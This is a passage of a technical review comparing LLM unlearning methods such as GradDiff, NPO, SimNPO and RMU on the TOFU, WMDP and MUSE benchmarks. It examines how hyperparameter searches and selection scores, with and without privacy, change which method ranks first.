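For each method, Dorna and colleagues chose the model with the highest harmonic mean of its memorisation and utility scores. The memorisation score, which is high when the model has forgotten, combines Extraction Strength with three other measures. The utility score combines Model Utility with the fluency of answers to forget-set questions. Their privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one under four membership attacks. They left it out of the selection because it needs that retrained model.

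They then ranked the chosen models twice, once with privacy and once without.

| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Combined, with privacy | Combined, without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
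| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Removing privacy from the score moves GradDiff from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. It changes the order of 19 of the 28 pairs of methods. Hyperparameters don't explain these changes, because both rankings cover the same eight models.

The score without privacy is flawed because it rewards methods for forgetting more than a model retrained without the forget set, which is the ideal. The retrained model has a memorisation score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58, apparently carried over from the ranking with privacy.) Six of the eight methods score higher, and GradDiff ranks first because it forgets far more than the retrained model does.

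Tuning on this score therefore favours over-unlearning. A milder GradDiff setting might have had a much better privacy score, but it would not have been selected if its forgetting score was too low. SimNPO's first place means only that it did best on privacy among models chosen without regard to privacy. Dorna and colleagues have released all the unlearned models from the study, so other researchers can apply a different selection rule without retraining.

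Li and colleagues also ran a hyperparameter search for each method, on the same model and forget set, but got a different order. Their combined score uses the same four forgetting measures, along with utility and fluency, but with different scaling. NPO and RMU tie at 0.58, followed by GradDiff at 0.52 and SimNPO at 0.47. The retrained model scores higher than every method, at 0.64. GradDiff's clear win over NPO in the ranking without privacy did not carry over to this comparison.

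### Tuned ascent methods against NPO and RMU

Wang and colleagues argued that careful tuning makes older ascent methods competitive with later ones. They chose a single λ for each method that uses it (2 for GradDiff, 10 for the KL variant and 20 for NPO) but used the same learning rate and number of epochs for every method, so the search was only partial. The table gives Extraction Strength (lower is better) on TOFU's forget sets after model mixing.

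| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| GradDiff | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| KL variant | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Refusal training | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
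| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

On Llama, GradDiff or the KL variant comes first on every forget set. On Phi-1.5, NPO beats both on the 1% and 10% sets, and the KL variant leads NPO by only 0.0002 on the 5% set. Across all six cases, the KL variant beats NPO four times and GradDiff beats it twice. These results support the claim that tuned ascent methods can rival NPO, but not that they are generally better.

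Plain gradient ascent has the lowest score on Phi-1.5's two larger sets, but that result does not hold when the answers are reworded. On reworded answers from the 5% set, it scores 0.235, almost the same as the original model's 0.237.

The comparison with NPO depends heavily on λ. The paper's appendix lists λ = 1 for NPO, while the main text recommends 20, and the scores in the table match the λ = 20 runs. On Llama's 5% set, GradDiff beats NPO by 0.44 to 0.61 when both use λ = 1, but NPO wins by 0.11 to 0.56 when both use λ = 20. This is a second clear case in which the winner depends on the shared configuration, at least after model mixing.

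RMU's poor scores are weaker evidence, because the retain loss had a weight of only 1 and the random target vector was probably very long. Dorna and colleagues object that the comparison uses only Extraction Strength as a score, so it doesn't penalise a model that forgets more than a retrained one would or that writes gibberish when asked about the forget set. They accept that their own benchmark has similar weaknesses to a lesser degree.

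Even so, a very low score for GradDiff in a new paper is worth checking. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of forgetting and utility, out of 100, for the chat version of Llama-2-7B. On TOFU's 1% set, GradDiff scored 68.0 and NPO scored 67.6. On the 10% set, GradDiff fell to 25.2 and NPO to 64.8. The forgetting score also measures how varied the model's wording is, so repetitive gibberish scores badly.

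The new method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with blurred attention, scored 76.3 on the 10% set, 51 points higher than GradDiff. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, which used λ = 2 and a different score, GradDiff was the best of the six methods on that set. GradDiff's collapse could therefore come from its settings, although the difference in scoring could also explain part of it. A sweep of λ would show how much of the 51-point lead depends on GradDiff's settings.

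### Leads that survive a search

Some new methods stay ahead even when the older ones are tuned too. Li and colleagues tuned the baselines' hyperparameters, although their search grids list no learning rates. BS-S, the version of their method that also unlearns whole answers sampled from the model, had the best combined score on TOFU in all nine combinations of three Llama models and three forget sets. Its lead over the best older method ranged from 0.01 to 0.06. BS-T, the version that works on single tokens, beat the best older method in four combinations, tied it in three and lost to it in two.

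PINT, the method of Shkabrii and colleagues, also kept its lead when they compared full frontiers. In one experiment, they gave each method nine runs. They tried nine learning rates for gradient ascent, and combined three learning rates with three values of one other setting for the other methods. A method with few settings therefore got a finer search instead of fewer runs.

In both cases, the researchers who invented the winning method also designed the search. They know their own method best and may unintentionally choose better ranges for it. A search by an independent team would be stronger evidence.

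**WMDP.** RMU was designed for hazardous knowledge, and its advantage there held up in Li and colleagues' comparison on Zephyr-7B:

| Method | MMLU (%) | Biology accuracy (%) | Cybersecurity accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58 | 64 | 45 |
| RMU | 55 | 29 | 27 |
| BS-S | 54 | 26 | 27 |
| WGA | 48 | 27 | 30 |
| SimNPO | 44 | 27 | 31 |
| NPO | 44 | 27 | 30 |
| GradDiff | 43 | 27 | 28 |

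RMU forgets slightly less biology than the other older methods but keeps at least seven points more general knowledge. BS-S forgets a little more than RMU but scores one point lower on MMLU, so neither is better on every score. RMU's weak results on TOFU do not predict its rank here.

*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) has a much larger search, including an experiment on WMDP's biology questions. In its main experiments, each comparison uses five separate searches of 500 trials, and every trial also includes retraining the model to see whether the knowledge returns. Five searches on the Llama model take about 35 hours on one GPU. Repeating the search shows how much the best score varies by luck, which a single search cannot show however many trials it has.

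A configuration can fail to transfer even between the two halves of MUSE, books and news articles. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* used a forget weight for GradDiff of 0.01 on the books and 1 on the news. SimNPO's β was 1 on the books and 0.05 on the news, while NPO's was 0.05 on both. Using the same forget weight on both halves would probably handicap GradDiff on one of them.

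### A partial tally

No one appears to have surveyed reported winners systematically, but the claims that NPO improves on GradDiff and that SimNPO improves on NPO recur often enough for a rough count. Each claim reflects how the newer method's inventors presented it.

The table includes comparisons in which each method had at least some hyperparameter search of its own, and a tie counts as a failure of the claim. For Peleg and colleagues, the table uses the best trade-off between forgotten facts and retain accuracy on the Challenger questions. For *Learning What to Forget*, it uses the final scores on the eight-billion-parameter model.

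| Study | NPO ahead of GradDiff | SimNPO ahead of NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 4 of 6 | – |
| Li and colleagues, TOFU | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| *Learning What to Forget*, TOFU | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Dorna and colleagues, with privacy | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Dorna and colleagues, without privacy | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Peleg and colleagues | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* | 0 of 2 | – |

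If Dorna and colleagues' results are counted once, NPO beats GradDiff in 15 or 16 of 22 comparisons, depending on whether privacy is included. SimNPO beats NPO in only two or three of 14. MANU, also reported to beat GradDiff, does not beat it in either of GEMMU's comparisons.

The comparisons are far from independent. Nine of the 14 for SimNPO come from Li and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with Wang and colleagues'. *Learning What to Forget* tuned its settings only on the 10% forget set and reused them on the other two. If we count studies instead of comparisons, NPO wins most comparisons in three of six studies and loses in two, and in the remaining one the result depends on the score. SimNPO wins in one of four studies and loses in two, and the result again depends on the score in the other.

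The tally excludes the changes in ranking between GradDiff and SimNPO that *UnlearningSoup* found after weight averaging, because averaging alters the models after training.

When a claim fails in this table, the original study's shared configuration may not be the reason, because the later studies often used newer models, different questions and different scores as well as more tuning. Separating these causes would require reproducing the published ranking with the original models, data and settings, and then searching for better settings for each method on the same models and data.
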